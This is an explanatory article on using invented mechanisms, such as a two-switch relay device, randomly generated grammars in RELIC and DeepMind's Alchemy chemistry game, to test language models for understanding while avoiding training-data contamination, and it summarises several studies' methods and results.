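# Invented mechanisms as tests of understanding in language models

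## What an invented mechanism is and why it is used as a test

A language model is a program that learns to continue text, and so to answer questions, from a very large body of text. Researchers test its abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. When a model correctly answers a question about real physics or chemistry, it may have worked out the answer, or the question (or one very like it) may have appeared with its answer in the training text. The presence of test material in training data is called contamination.

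An invented mechanism is a system of parts and rules that someone makes up for a test. Its behaviour follows from the rules, so a program can compute the right answer to any question about it. Examples include the grammar of a made-up language and a universe in which gravity weakens faster with distance than it does in ours. Evaluators usually write a generator, a program that draws mechanisms and questions at random and computes the answers, instead of writing many mechanisms by hand. Each mechanism the generator draws, together with its questions, is called an instance. *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (2026) describes RuleWorld, a collection of this kind with 4.94 million rules that deliberately defy common sense. In one of them, entering a forest sets the visitor on fire.

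### Copies, variants and siblings

Contamination comes in three grades. The training data may contain the test item itself, a close variant (the same problem reworded or with different names), or other items from the generator that made the test. In the third case, the model has trained on similar items but not on the test item. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that uses a similar scale, from exact duplication to leakage of the task as a whole. The review found no detection method that works reliably across types of contamination, stages of training and degrees of access to the model.

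In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of putting exact copies of a test in a model's training data. They trained small models, of 34 to 344 million parameters, from scratch on text that held between zero and 3,162 copies of the test portion of MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics with 5,000 test problems. With ten copies or fewer, the models did about as badly as those trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or, separately, changed the numbers in them, accuracy fell back to practically zero. The models had memorised the text without learning any mathematics from it. A hundred copies is heavy contamination, though, at about 140 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads), or some 2% of everything the largest model trained on.

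Larger models transfer more of what they learn from one wording of a problem to another. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested two seven-billion-parameter mathematics models whose developers had confirmed training them on MATH's training problems. They gave the models each problem in its original form, reworded, and reworded with new numbers. In one original problem, Jack has a stack of six books that is 12 inches thick, with 80 pages to the inch, and the model must find the average number of pages per book (160). The reworded version gives Maria a pile of tomes and keeps the numbers. The third version has five notebooks, 15 inches and 90 pages to the inch, which makes the answer 270. The models had to answer without written reasoning, on the theory that a memorised answer needs no working.

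Qwen2.5-Math got 49.3% of the original MATH problems right in this way, 43.1% of the reworded ones and 31.3% of those with new numbers. For DeepSeek-Math the figures were 37.3%, 30.0% and 20.4%. On a problem set that appeared after both models' training, the originals had no significant advantage over the versions with new numbers. On MATH, more than half of that advantage remained after rewording. *CleanScore* (2026), which deliberately leaked benchmark items to a model, found similarly that about half of a 49-point effect remained after a complete rewrite.

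Developers filter their training data, mostly by searching for runs of words shared with test items. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a search for matching sequences of eight units and notes that a paraphrased or translated item will get through. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) examined how much gets through in the case of Olmo 3, a model whose makers publish its training data. They searched about 260 gigabytes of those data for semantic duplicates, which are training examples that look different from a test item but teach whatever is needed to solve it. A second language model judged the closest matches.

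Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one such duplicate, as did 75.9% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. None of the published filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. Some duplication of MBPP is expected, since exercises like flattening a nested list are common wherever programming is taught. It is harder to excuse that one of Olmo 3's training sets held exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team reported scores. The team has since corrected this.

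The same study also tested whether training on some of a generator's stories improves accuracy on others. MuSR includes 250 murder mysteries, each a long story written from a logic tree that fixes the suspects' means, motives and opportunities. Spiesberger and colleagues split the mysteries into two halves and trained Olmo 3 on one half, using either the stories themselves or new stories written from the same trees. Accuracy on the unseen half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, as large a gain as on the half used for training.

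They then tried a dose they considered realistic, with four duplicates of each seen story in a training set of 10,000 examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher on unseen mysteries than the same models did after clean training, though part of Olmo 3's gap arose because its clean version got worse. The models gained little or nothing on a separate set of detective puzzles, but Olmo 3 was already near chance on those, so this is weak evidence about whether a wider skill improved.

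Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalization, meaning that the gain extends to the rest of the benchmark but no further. New instances from a test generator therefore offer no protection if the model has trained on older ones. The same problem comes up again with CLadder, a test of causal questions generated from graphs. But on ZebraLogic, training on rewritten puzzles barely helped, and one combination of rewrites lowered the model's score by eight to nine points.

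The case for training models on such material is also growing. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) reports that fictional worlds built from rules alone can train capable search agents. *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark of synthetic library records, notes that records made after a model's training cannot overlap directly with its training data but keep any bias from the process that made them.

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026), however, compared original with paraphrased items on 47 released models and found that contamination raises the scores of most of them by similar amounts, which leaves the rankings mostly intact. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) cites a related result from image recognition, where accuracy on test sets that researchers had reused for years closely tracked accuracy on new ones. These results are reassuring for someone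 choosing between two models, but they help much less in judging whether a given model can work out how an unfamiliar system behaves, because that judgment depends on the absolute score.

### A device with two switches

A mechanism with two switches, a relay and a lamp is enough to show what such a test can detect. Switches A and B can each be freely set to on or off. Relay C is on when A is on and B is off. Lamp D is on when C or B is on.

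This is a structural causal model, a set of variables in which a stated function computes each variable from its direct causes. The functions here are

C = A and not B
D = C or B

while A and B take their values from outside. Putting the first line into the second gives D = (A and not B) or B, which simplifies to D = A or B. Someone who only watches the switches and the lamp could therefore sum up the device in a shorter rule, "D is on when A or B is on", and would never catch it in an error.

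An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of its usual causes. Forcing C off means replacing the function for C with "off" and leaving the function for D unchanged. The table lists every case.

| A | B | C, undisturbed | D, undisturbed | "A or B" | D, with C forced off | D, with C forced on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | off | off | off | on |
| on | off | on | on | on | **off** | on |
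| off | on | off | on | on | on | on |
| on | on | off | on | on | on | on |

The short rule gives the wrong answer in two of the twelve cases. When A is on, B is off and C is forced off, it predicts light, but the lamp goes out. In the top row, where both switches are off, forcing C on lights the lamp, but the rule predicts no light. A model could use the short rule without representing the relay at all and still score 83% on a test that drew its questions evenly from all twelve cases. The rule is a shortcut, a feature of the test items that predicts the answer without use of the mechanism, and exposing it depends on choosing questions where the rule fails.

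### Gears, and what would count as understanding

People who write about AI often describe the difference between the short rule and the device itself with the term "gears-level", from the discussion forum LessWrong. A gears-level model is one whose parts constrain each other the way interlocking gears do. LessWrong's *Gears-Level* page lists three tests for such a model, taken from Valentine's post *Gears in Understanding* (2017).

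1. If the model makes a prediction and the prediction fails, how much else can one infer from the failure?
2. How incoherent is it to imagine that the model is accurate and yet one of its variables is different?
3. If one forgot the value of a variable, could one work it out again from the rest?

The two-function account of the device does well on all three tests. Suppose A is on, B is off, someone forces C off and the lamp stays lit. Then either D's rule is wrong or some path leads to the lamp without passing through C, which narrows the search for the error. When the short rule fails, one learns little more than that it is wrong. The two functions also rule out C being on while D is off. And a person who forgot the state of C could work it out from the switches, or from a lit lamp with B off. John Wentworth adds on the same page that a gears-level model makes predictions about the inside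 of a system that could turn out false even if every prediction about its outward behaviour came true. The short rule makes no prediction about C. Valentine warned that the three tests do not fully define the property, and that a model can be valuable without it.

People disagree about whether passing such tests amounts to understanding. *Machine understanding*, a review of the philosophy and the practice by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, distinguishes two families of answers. In model-based accounts, understanding consists of what a system has inside it, such as a representation of how the parts depend on each other, while in ability-based accounts it consists of what the system can do.

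Their example is a pair of programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a table of measured distances and scores 83% on an assessment. EQUATION computes half of *g* times the time squared, ignoring air friction, and scores 76%. Someone who equates understanding with the benchmark score has to prefer LOOK-UP. Someone who ties understanding to abilities does not have to, because LOOK-UP fails when a time is missing from its table, while EQUATION still works.

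On this account, the most important ability is answering questions of the form "what if things had been different?", an idea the review takes from the philosopher James Woodward. A question about an intervention on the relay has this form. Tests with invented mechanisms suit this account well because they consist of questions and answers. On a model-based account, the same scores are only indirect evidence about what goes on inside the system. Chen and colleagues caution that, on either account, good performance on a measure becomes poor evidence of understanding when developers optimise a system for that measure.

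### What a good test has to satisfy

The mechanism has to be new to the model. The murder mysteries show that it may not be new even if the exact item is absent from the training data.

The model must be able to work out the answer from the material it is given. A mechanism or an answer is identifiable when the description or data narrow it down to one possibility. If the evaluator states the two functions, the device is identifiable. It is not identifiable if the model receives only a record of the four undisturbed settings, even with the relay included. B and C are never on together in that record, because C needs B off, so "D is on when C or B is on" and "D is on when exactly one of them is on" both fit. Telling them apart requires forcing C on while B is on and checking whether D stays on. A model that has only the record would have to guess what happens in that case, and would lose marks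 for guessing wrong. An evaluator can find such gaps in advance by counting the mechanisms that fit the evidence.

A difference in scores between two tests is meaningful only if the tests are about equally hard. This applies when two models face different draws of the generator, and when one model faces a familiar system and then an invented one. Devices with the same number of parts can still differ in difficulty. Suppose a second device has as many parts as the first, but C is on when both A and B are on, and D is on whenever C is. A short rule again covers all four undisturbed settings ("D is on when A and B are on"). When C is forced on or off, however, this rule fails in four of the eight cases, compared with two for the first device's rule. A model that relied on the shortcut would therefore score 67% on the full set of twelve questions, against 83% for the first device.

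These demands conflict. "A doorbell" is a complete description for most readers because they already know what the button does. The relay and the lamp need twenty words, and a device with twenty relays would need about two hundred. A stranger mechanism needs a longer description because the evaluator can rely less on what the reader already knows. A wrong answer may then come from losing track of the text rather than from misunderstanding the causes. RuleWorld's design has this problem. *Beyond Factual Knowledge* sets difficulty by the number of rules that a question needs, up to eight, and the model must also find those rules in a large shared pool. Lower accuracy on questions that need more rules could come from the extra inference steps or the extra search.

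Supplying observations instead of rules still leaves many cases to cover. Ten free switches have 1,024 possible settings, before counting any that someone forces.

### Renaming, altering and drawing anew

Evaluators have three ways to make a mechanism unfamiliar, and they strike different bargains between novelty and length.

The easiest way to invent a mechanism is to rename a known system. The names, wording and layout change, but the rules stay the same. The switches become valves or nonsense words, and the lamp becomes a pump. The result is a semantic duplicate by the standard of Spiesberger and colleagues, and the figures from Lan and colleagues suggest that a model can still give a memorised answer after a good deal of rewording. Renaming is still useful as a control, because if accuracy drops when only the names have changed, the model was relying on the names.

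Altering a known law means keeping a real system and changing one of its rules, for instance by making gravity fall off with the cube of the distance instead of the square. The change can be stated in one sentence because the rest of the system stays the same, but this also means that little is new. Knowledge of real mechanics helps with the unaltered parts, while the habit of applying the real law interferes with the altered one, so a test mixes the two effects. *Absurd World* (2026) studies that habit by breaking everyday scenarios down into symbols, actions, rules and sequences of events, and changing these separately to test whether a model follows the given rules or falls back on what is normally true.

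Drawing a new structure means choosing new parts and connections. *ORDER* (2026) does this for robots and other embodied systems by applying a fictitious physics to familiar-looking objects, in which a "Rubescent Decay Field" governs whatever is red. Such a structure has no real counterpart for a model to recall, and its description is the longest of the three. The generator also limits how many structures can be new. Suppose a program makes devices like the one above by drawing any rule for C from the states of A and B, and any rule for D from the states of C and B. Two inputs allow sixteen rules, so the program can produce only 256 devices. A few thousand training draws would probably include all of them, even any held-out worlds, which are mechanisms that a test's makers keep unpublished so that no model can train on them.

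## Invented grammars stated in full in the prompt

The simplest test with an invented mechanism states every rule in the prompt, so the prompt always determines the answer and the model doesn't have to infer any rules. Formal grammars suit this kind of test because a grammar is a list of rules for building strings of words, and the rules either produce a given string or they don't.

Take a language with three words, "zib", "mo" and "tek", and these rules:

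- S becomes A B, or B A
- A becomes "zib", or A "mo"
- B becomes "tek"

Building a sentence means starting from S and replacing capital letters until only words remain. S gives A B. A can become A "mo" and then "zib mo", and B becomes "tek", so "zib mo tek" is valid. "Zib tek mo" is not valid, because a sentence that opens with "zib" must come from A B, and every sentence made that way ends in "tek". The two strings contain the same words, so counting words cannot distinguish them. Of the six possible orders of the three words, only "zib mo tek" and "tek zib mo" are valid.

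### How RELIC makes its grammars and strings

*RELIC* (Recognition of Languages In-Context; Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2025) generates exercises of this kind. The model receives a grammar and a string, and has to say whether the string belongs to the language the grammar defines.

The generator starts from four numbers: how many words the grammar may have, how many category symbols (the capital letters above), and how many rules of each of two kinds. One kind replaces a symbol with two symbols, and the other replaces it with a single word. The toy rule that turns A into A "mo" mixes the two, so RELIC would split it into "A becomes A C" and "C becomes 'mo'", giving the toy grammar six rules. The program picks rules at random from all possible rules, then deletes any that can never contribute to a finished string. A typical line in the prompt is "S -> NT97 NT1". From about 1,000 such grammars,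 the researchers kept 200 with each of the four numbers below 500, chosen so that the numbers varied as independently as possible.

To generate a valid string, the program starts at S and chooses among the applicable rules with equal probability. To generate an invalid one, it joins words at random, and a parser discards any result that the grammar can produce. The aim was ten strings of each type at every length from 1 to 50 words, though some grammars cannot produce that many.

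A standard parser works upwards from single words. In "zib mo tek", the words are an A, a C and a B. "Zib mo" is an A followed by a C, which makes a longer A, while "mo tek" matches no rule. The longer A and the B, "tek", then make an S, so the string is valid. In "zib tek mo", the first two words make an S, but no rule joins an S to the C that follows. "Tek mo" matches no rule either, so the parser rejects the string.

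The parser's work grows in proportion to the number of rules and to the cube of the string's length. A three-word string has four places where the parser must try joining two neighbouring pieces, and a fifty-word string has 20,825. With 500 rules to try at each place, a naive program makes about ten million comparisons, which takes a computer little time but is far more than a language model could write out. Researchers can therefore adjust the difficulty by changing the grammar's size and the string's length independently.

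Random invalid strings are easier to spot than "zib tek mo". In the toy language, 25 of the 27 possible three-word strings are invalid. Someone who checked only that a string had one "zib", one "tek" and every other word "mo" would correctly reject 21 of those 25, and 223 of the 241 invalid five-word strings. RELIC's code can also make harder invalid strings by slightly editing valid ones. Petty and colleagues did not use these in their reported results because the models already did badly on the easier ones.

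### What happens as the grammars grow

The test covered eight models, with the OpenAI ones run in April and May 2025. Accuracy was the average of the scores on valid and invalid strings, so a model that always gave the same answer would get 50%. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored highest at 70.4%. GPT-4.1-mini got 63.4% and o4-mini 59.2%. The other five scored between 47.9% and 54.1%.

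Some models did well on small grammars. Accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of two-symbol rules, and every model scored at or below chance as that number approached 500. Accuracy also fell as strings got longer, most steeply somewhere between 5 and 15 words, depending on the model. GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4.1-mini classified nearly all 50-word strings as valid, while GPT-4.1 classified most strings as invalid at every length.

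These results are old for such a fast-moving field, and they do not show where a current model would fail. The low score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, may also partly reflect its limit of 2,048 tokens per answer, which leaves little room for working through a long string.

As with the two-switch devices, difficulty depends on more than size. Accuracy varied considerably between grammars with similar numbers of rules, and the same grammars were hard for most of the models. The type of rule also matters. RELIC's grammars are context-free, meaning that a rule can replace a symbol regardless of the symbols next to it. In a context-sensitive grammar, whether a rule applies can depend on those neighbouring symbols. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) reports some success on context-free languages and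 a sharp drop in performance on context-sensitive ones.

### Working it out or guessing

Petty and colleagues read the reasoning that the models wrote before their answers, where it was visible. On small problems, a model could do what a parser does. GPT-4.1-mini derived a five-word string by trying the possible splits and applying one rule three times. On harder problems, models made mistakes, or abandoned the method and argued from irrelevant features such as the string's length. The DeepSeek model rejected one string because it lacked the word "t27", which was not in the grammar. The string was in fact invalid, so the answer counted as correct.

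To measure the change of method, the researchers had GPT-5 sort answers from the three GPT-4.1 models into those that tried to derive the string (or prove that no derivation exists) and those that guessed from surface features. Its labels matched human labels on 83% of 62 sample answers. The share of answers in the first group peaked at short string lengths and then fell quickly. The amount of text the models wrote similarly peaked at around a tenth of the limit on their output and then shrank, although a correct method needs more steps for every added word.

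OpenAI does not show the full working of o3 and o4-mini, but their token counts also rose and then fell. Petty and colleagues conclude that these models, too, start guessing on hard problems, and call this "quiet quitting". The token counts show that the models stopped doing more work when the task required more. They are weaker evidence of guessing, since a short answer could also come from a real attempt that went wrong early. Models whose working is visible are more useful for testing understanding. If a model describes the right procedure and carries it out on five words but not on thirty, it understands the rules but fails to apply them many times over.

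### How many grammars there are

RELIC's case for novelty rests on counting. Suppose a grammar has *n* category symbols besides S, and *t* words. A rule that turns one of these symbols into two others involves three choices, so there are *n*³ such rules, and there are *n* × *t* rules that turn a symbol into a word. The proof sets aside 2*n* rules which guarantee that every symbol can be reached from S and can end in a word. Each of the remaining rules can then be in the grammar or out of it, and every such choice doubles the total. The number of grammars is therefore at least

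2^(*n*³ + *nt* − 2*n*)

and each comes with *t*^ℓ possible strings of length ℓ.

With three symbols and three words, as in the toy language once C is added, the formula gives 2^30, or just over a billion grammars. With ten of each it gives 2^1080, a number with 326 digits. The generator of two-switch devices could make only 256 devices. Many of the billion small grammars differ only in their names, but three symbols and three words allow only 36 renamings, so nearly 30 million grammars remain. Different grammars can also produce the same strings, so the number of distinct languages is lower still. At the sizes RELIC uses, the chance that a freshly drawn grammar and string appeared in training data is still negligible.

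The argument rules out that the model has memorised a particular item, but the model may still have seen this type of task before. Parsing with a context-free grammar is a standard topic in computer science courses, with published algorithms. Petty and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that success on RELIC would show that a model can apply a known solution to a new instance, not that it can devise a solution.

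The count also doesn't rule out that practice on some grammars helps with others, as practice did with the murder mysteries in MuSR and with CLadder's causal questions, discussed later. The researchers trained two small Gemma 3 models, of one and four billion parameters, on RELIC problems, and neither improved measurably over five training runs. This is mild reassurance at most, because the training data gave only "yes" or "no" answers without worked derivations, and the researchers suggest that training on derivations might do better.

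### Translating between two invented languages

A model can score half marks on yes-or-no questions by guessing. A follow-up, *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026), instead asks models to translate whole sentences. Each rule in its grammars has two halves, one for each language. For example, one rule can pair "verb, then object" with "object, then verb", and another can pair a word with its translation. Applying the rules therefore produces a sentence and its translation together, and the model's answer must match that translation exactly.

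GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini were close to perfect on the shortest sentences and the smallest grammars, which had as few as 25 rules. Accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew towards 10,000 rules, and less sharply as the sentences got longer. Changing the target language's word order made almost no difference, even for object-verb-subject order, which fewer than 1% of the world's languages use. In most of its errors, GPT-5 chose the wrong word from the target language, left a word untranslated or dropped one. Since larger grammars come with larger vocabularies, much of the decline may come from having more words to search through, as in RuleWorld.

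Petty and colleagues describe their made-up vocabularies as a guarantee against contamination, but their results show that made-up words can still be more or less familiar to a model. With the rules unchanged, accuracy was highest when the target words used Latin letters, lower with Cyrillic and lower still with Hebrew. With Hebrew vowel marks, it was 0% at every grammar size and sentence length. They suggest that models drift towards character sequences they saw often in training. Computers can also store the marks on a Hebrew letter in more than one order, so exact matching might have rejected some answers that looked right. Either way, two tests with the same rules can differ greatly in difficulty because of surface form alone.

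### Rules written in plain English

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested the claim that a language model only reproduces superficial patterns in text, such as which words tend to occur together. They wrote their rules by hand in ordinary English, without example answers, and set tasks whose correct answers look unlike any familiar text. Letter pairs such as "qw", "jx" and "kz" hardly ever occur in English, so a model that merely continued with likely letters would avoid them.

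Each task ran 50 times on GPT-4o, OLMo 2, a Llama 3 model without instruction training, and Qwen3 with its reasoning mode on and off. In one set of tasks, the first prompt asked for an ordinary English story, and the second asked for the same but also listed rare letter pairs. The third presented those pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. In GPT-4o's stories, the median share of rare pairs was zero for the first prompt, 0.2% for the second and 57% for the third. OLMo and Qwen with reasoning showed the same pattern. Llama barely used the pairs even when told to, and its output for the third prompt was not reliably different from its output for the second. These results show that listing the pairs in the prompt is not enough to make a model use them. The stories may still have been meaningless, since a string of rare pairs with no grammar behind it would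 score just as well.

In a second set, the model had to add an irrelevant verb next to each main verb and mark it with "-qw". When the prompt specified that the extra verb should be unrelated in meaning, the verbs in each pair became less similar in every model.

The translation tasks had answer keys and are harder to get right by accident. In one, a sentence meaning "Mary spoke to her mother" is translated from one language into another as "Mary gjyqazkjx pxmqiMary". The verb's past-tense ending is "-qw" in the first language but "-jx" in the second, where "-qw" marks the future, so copying the ending would change the tense. The verb also moves to the middle, and "mother" becomes "she-before-Mary" ("px", "mqi", "Mary"). A harder version uses digits and punctuation, so "Her mother's cat was happy" becomes 354075608095! followed by a hyphen to close the sentence. Zeros separate the words,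 which are 354 (pronoun, female, possessive), 756 (parent, female, possessive), 8 (cat) and 95! (to be, past, good feeling). The digit 5 means "female" in the first two words and "past" in the last.

On the version with letters, every model came closer to the key than random strings did. This is a low bar because the answer shares characters with the prompt, so simple copying would help. The version with digits removes most of that overlap. On it, Qwen with reasoning reached a median similarity to the key of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1 and sometimes matched the key exactly, while GPT-4o reached a median of 0.06 and OLMo and Llama were at zero. Zimmerman and colleagues present their results as proof that some models can follow rules of this sort, not as evidence of reasoning or human-like understanding. The exact matches support that modest claim well. However, prose rules leave more room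 for interpretation than a formal grammar, and the researchers note that their keys may omit other correct translations.

Zimmerman and colleagues wrote their 17 rules by hand, so they could not rely on a counting argument to show that the rules were new. They searched eight large training collections for 19 phrases from their prompts and answers. They found only one, "0 is the space symbol", in places such as the manual of an embroidery program. Such a search misses paraphrases, as developers' filters do, and nobody outside OpenAI can search GPT-4o's training data. During early trials, ChatGPT also appeared to recall part of a rule weeks after the team had tested that rule. The team writes that proving the rules were absent from the training data would be "a substantial research project in its own right".

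## Alchemy: a fictional chemistry redrawn for every episode

In Alchemy, a game from the AI company DeepMind, the player has to discover the rules by experiment, whereas RELIC puts every rule in the prompt. Wang, King and colleagues (*Alchemy*, 2021) designed the game for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from the points it scores. Other researchers have since tried the game on language models.

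In each trial, the player sees a table with three stones, twelve potions and a cauldron. The stones differ in size, colour and shape, and a light on each stone shows its value, which is −3, −1, 1 or 15 points. Dipping a stone into a potion uses up the potion and may change the stone's appearance and value. Dropping a stone into the cauldron scores its current value. An episode has ten trials, each with new stones and potions. The chemistry (the rules for what potions do and what stones are worth) stays the same throughout an episode and changes for the next one.

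### The cube behind the stones

Every stone has a hidden state of three coordinates, each either −1 or +1. The eight possible states are the corners of a cube. A potion changes one coordinate in one direction, which moves the stone along an edge of the cube, and has no effect if the coordinate already has that value. A stone's value is the sum of its coordinates, except that the corner with three +1s is worth 15 instead of 3. Of the other seven corners, one is worth −3, three are worth −1, and three are worth 1.

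To make a chemistry, the generator sets what the corners look like, in one of 32 ways. In the simplest of these, each coordinate matches one visible feature, such as colour. In the others, some potions change two features at once. The generator also assigns the six potion colours to the six possible moves, in one of 48 ways, and selects which edges of the cube exist, in one of 109 ways. Multiplying the three numbers gives 167,424 chemistries, the total Wang and colleagues report.

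Some edges of the cube are missing because some potions work only on some stones. The generator imposes up to three conditions of the form "potions that change this coordinate work only while that other coordinate has this value". A single condition removes two parallel edges. The conditions must leave every corner reachable from every other. Zero, one, two and three conditions are equally likely, so a quarter of episodes have a complete cube.

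### Six routes to the best stone

In one possible chemistry, the coordinates match colour, size and shape. Green potions turn purple stones blue, turquoise potions make small stones large, and yellow potions make round stones pointy. Red, pink and orange potions do the reverse. A small round purple stone is worth −3 and a large pointy blue one is worth 15.

On a complete cube, one green, one turquoise and one yellow potion, used in any order, turn the worst stone into the best. This gives six shortest sequences, and in each the stone's value goes from −3 to −1 to 1 to 15. Removing any of the three edges at the worst corner or the three at the best corner eliminates two of these sequences, while removing any of the six edges in between eliminates one.

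Now suppose turquoise and pink work only on purple stones. This removes two edges that small blue stones would need to become large. The edge for round stones is a middle one, and the edge for pointy stones leads into the best corner.

| Order of potions | Only the middle edge missing | Only the edge into the best corner missing | Both missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| green, turquoise, yellow | fails | works | fails |
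| green, yellow, turquoise | works | fails | fails |
| yellow, green, turquoise | works | fails | fails |
| turquoise, green, yellow | works | works | works |
| turquoise, yellow, green | works | works | works |
| yellow, turquoise, green | works | works | works |

Alchemy's generator never removes just one edge, so only the case in the last column can occur in the game. Three of the six sequences remain, and turquoise comes before green in all of them.

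The condition also means that the player sometimes has to lower a stone's value before raising it. A small pointy blue stone is worth 1 and differs from the best stone only in size, but turquoise has no effect on it. The player has to turn it purple with red, which lowers its value to −1, then enlarge it with turquoise and turn it blue again with green.

The generator's rules imply that a quarter of the graphs with three conditions have no three-potion route from the worst corner to the best. The shortest route then takes five potions and loses value partway. This happens in one episode out of sixteen, so two chemistries from the same generator can differ considerably in difficulty.

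### What changes and what stays

Each episode changes how the corners look, what the potions do and which edges exist. The other rules stay the same. Potions come in three pairs with opposite effects: red and green, yellow and orange, and pink and turquoise. Each colour moves stones in only one direction, wherever it works. Within an episode, stones that look alike behave alike. Across episodes, values follow the same formula and missing edges follow the same kind of condition.

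Knowing the fixed part makes experiments far more informative. A player who knows that green and red are a pair, and sees green turn a purple stone blue, also knows what red will do to the resulting stone without testing it. When a potion has no effect, the stone may already be at that end of the cube, or an edge may be missing, and trying the other potion in the pair can help the player tell which.

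Wang and colleagues intended a program to learn these regularities over many episodes, a process called meta-learning, or learning to learn. To show how much perfect knowledge of the regularities helps, they wrote an "ideal observer". This program starts with every possible chemistry, rules out those that conflict with what it has seen, and chooses the actions with the highest expected score for the current trial.

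Alchemy's generator can produce far fewer variants than RELIC's, but that is less of a problem here. A player who had memorised all 167,424 chemistries would still have to work out which one applied in the current episode, as the ideal observer does.

A language model is more likely to have seen the fixed part of the game in training, including what it is supposed to discover by playing, because the 2021 paper lists the principles and the potion pairs, and the code is public. Sawyer, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments*, questioned their models and found no knowledge of the potion pairs or of the highest and lowest values, and little knowledge of the game in general. Later models may still have learned the fixed rules, since Sawyer and colleagues' own paper also describes them. Redrawing some of the fixed part would partly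 solve this. For instance, six colours can form three pairs in fifteen ways, and Alchemy has only ever used one.

### The agents of 2021

The first agents tested on Alchemy, IMPALA and V-MPO, did badly even though they were strong reinforcement-learning agents for their time. They averaged 140.2 and 156.2 points per episode, while a simple strategy of dipping random stones into random potions until a stone was worth 15 scored 145.7. The ideal observer averaged 284.4, and a program that knew the chemistry from the start averaged 288.5. In training, each agent had played about 4.4 million episodes, enough to encounter every chemistry about 27 times on average.

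V-MPO scored only 155.4 on a version of the game that replaced the pictures with lists of numbers, so difficulty with vision and movement was not the main cause of its low score. It used as many potions in the last trial as in the first, whereas the ideal observer used fewer in the last. Its choices looked more like those of a player who ignored the potion pairs than those of one who knew them. When Wang and colleagues gave it the current chemistry as an extra input in the number version, its score rose almost to the ideal observer's, which showed that it could use a chemistry but hadn't learned to work one out.

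A follow-up the same year traced much of the failure to the form of the agent's inputs and actions. In the number version, an agent picks a potion by its place in a list, and the same place can hold a pink potion in one trial and an orange one in the next. In *How to Learn and Represent Abstractions*, AlKhamissi, Srinivasan and colleagues (2021) let their agent pick a colour instead, and told it how many potions of each colour were left. They also penalised wasted moves during training. This much smaller agent, trained on a single graphics processor, scored 272.85. With the same chemistry, it scored 243.83 when given the original input and 156.34 when given the original actions as well.

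Even the successful agent tried potions that it could have known would fail if it had fully grasped the potion pairs or the rule that a colour works in the same direction everywhere. AlKhamissi and colleagues also measured how much the missing edges matter. The ideal observer scored 313.31 in episodes with a complete cube, compared with 284.42 over all episodes, so a raw score depends partly on which chemistries the player drew.

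### Whether language models improve across trials

Sawyer and colleagues turned the number version into text and gave it to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o4-mini and GPT-4o. Their stones are small or large, round or pointy, and blue or purple, so each potion changes one feature at a time. That leaves 41,856 chemistries. Trials lasted up to 20 steps, and each model played ten episodes under each set of conditions. To account for luck in the draw of stones and potions, the researchers divided each score by the score of a program that knew the chemistry and had the same draw.

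The researchers varied the prompt and the model's access to earlier trials. The prompt either described only the basic gameplay or also stated fixed rules, including the potion pairs and the highest and lowest values. The model either saw the full record of the episode so far or wrote a summary after each trial and saw only that summary and the current trial. The researchers measured improvement as the average score in the last five trials minus the score in the first.

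With neither aid, Gemini beat the random rule, and o4-mini beat it by a smaller margin. The agents of 2021 had barely beaten it. Claude and GPT-4o did not beat it by a statistically significant margin. No model improved significantly across trials. For Gemini, this may be because it already did well in the first trial and had less room to improve. The ideal observer also usually narrows the possibilities sharply within one trial.

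Stating the fixed rules raised the scores of Claude, o4-mini and GPT-4o dramatically and Gemini's slightly. With the rules, Claude and Gemini also began to improve significantly from trial to trial. Summaries raised every model's average score by less than the rules did, but every model except o4-mini improved across trials when it used them. The full record already contained everything that went into the summaries, so the models made better use of the same evidence after writing down what it showed.

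Using both aids gave about the same scores as the rules alone. Sawyer and colleagues take this as a sign that summarising led the models to something like the fixed rules. One set of published notes suggests otherwise, because it records facts about the current chemistry but misses a rule that applies to every chemistry. Gemini was given the chemistry of the worked example, in which turquoise appeared to work only on purple stones. After the first trial, it wrongly listed the large pointy blue stone among those worth 1, but by the end of the fifth it had correctly identified that stone as the best. It also recorded that pink has no effect, even though it had found that turquoise makes small purple stones large. Since pink and turquoise are a pair, pink should make large purple stones small.

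The experiment also couldn't show learning across episodes, because the researchers cleared the models' record after each one. It mostly measured how well a model works out one chemistry over ten trials, a narrower skill than the meta-learning Alchemy was built to test.

In a further test, the chemistry changed without warning halfway through a run of 20 trials. Given summaries and some of the fixed rules, Gemini and Claude scored lower at first and then recovered fully. GPT-4o had played well before the change, but afterwards neither it nor o4-mini did better than the random rule. Without these aids, Gemini's and Claude's performance also collapsed. A model that has noted a potion's effect may keep relying on the note after the effect has changed.

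With only ten episodes, the lack of a significant improvement is weak evidence that none took place. The four models also date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind current ones. Some of their errors had nothing to do with chemistry. For example, when Claude had the fixed rules, it dropped at least one stone of negative value into the cauldron in 20 to 25% of trials, which even the random rule never does.

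### Which parts a small transformer learns first

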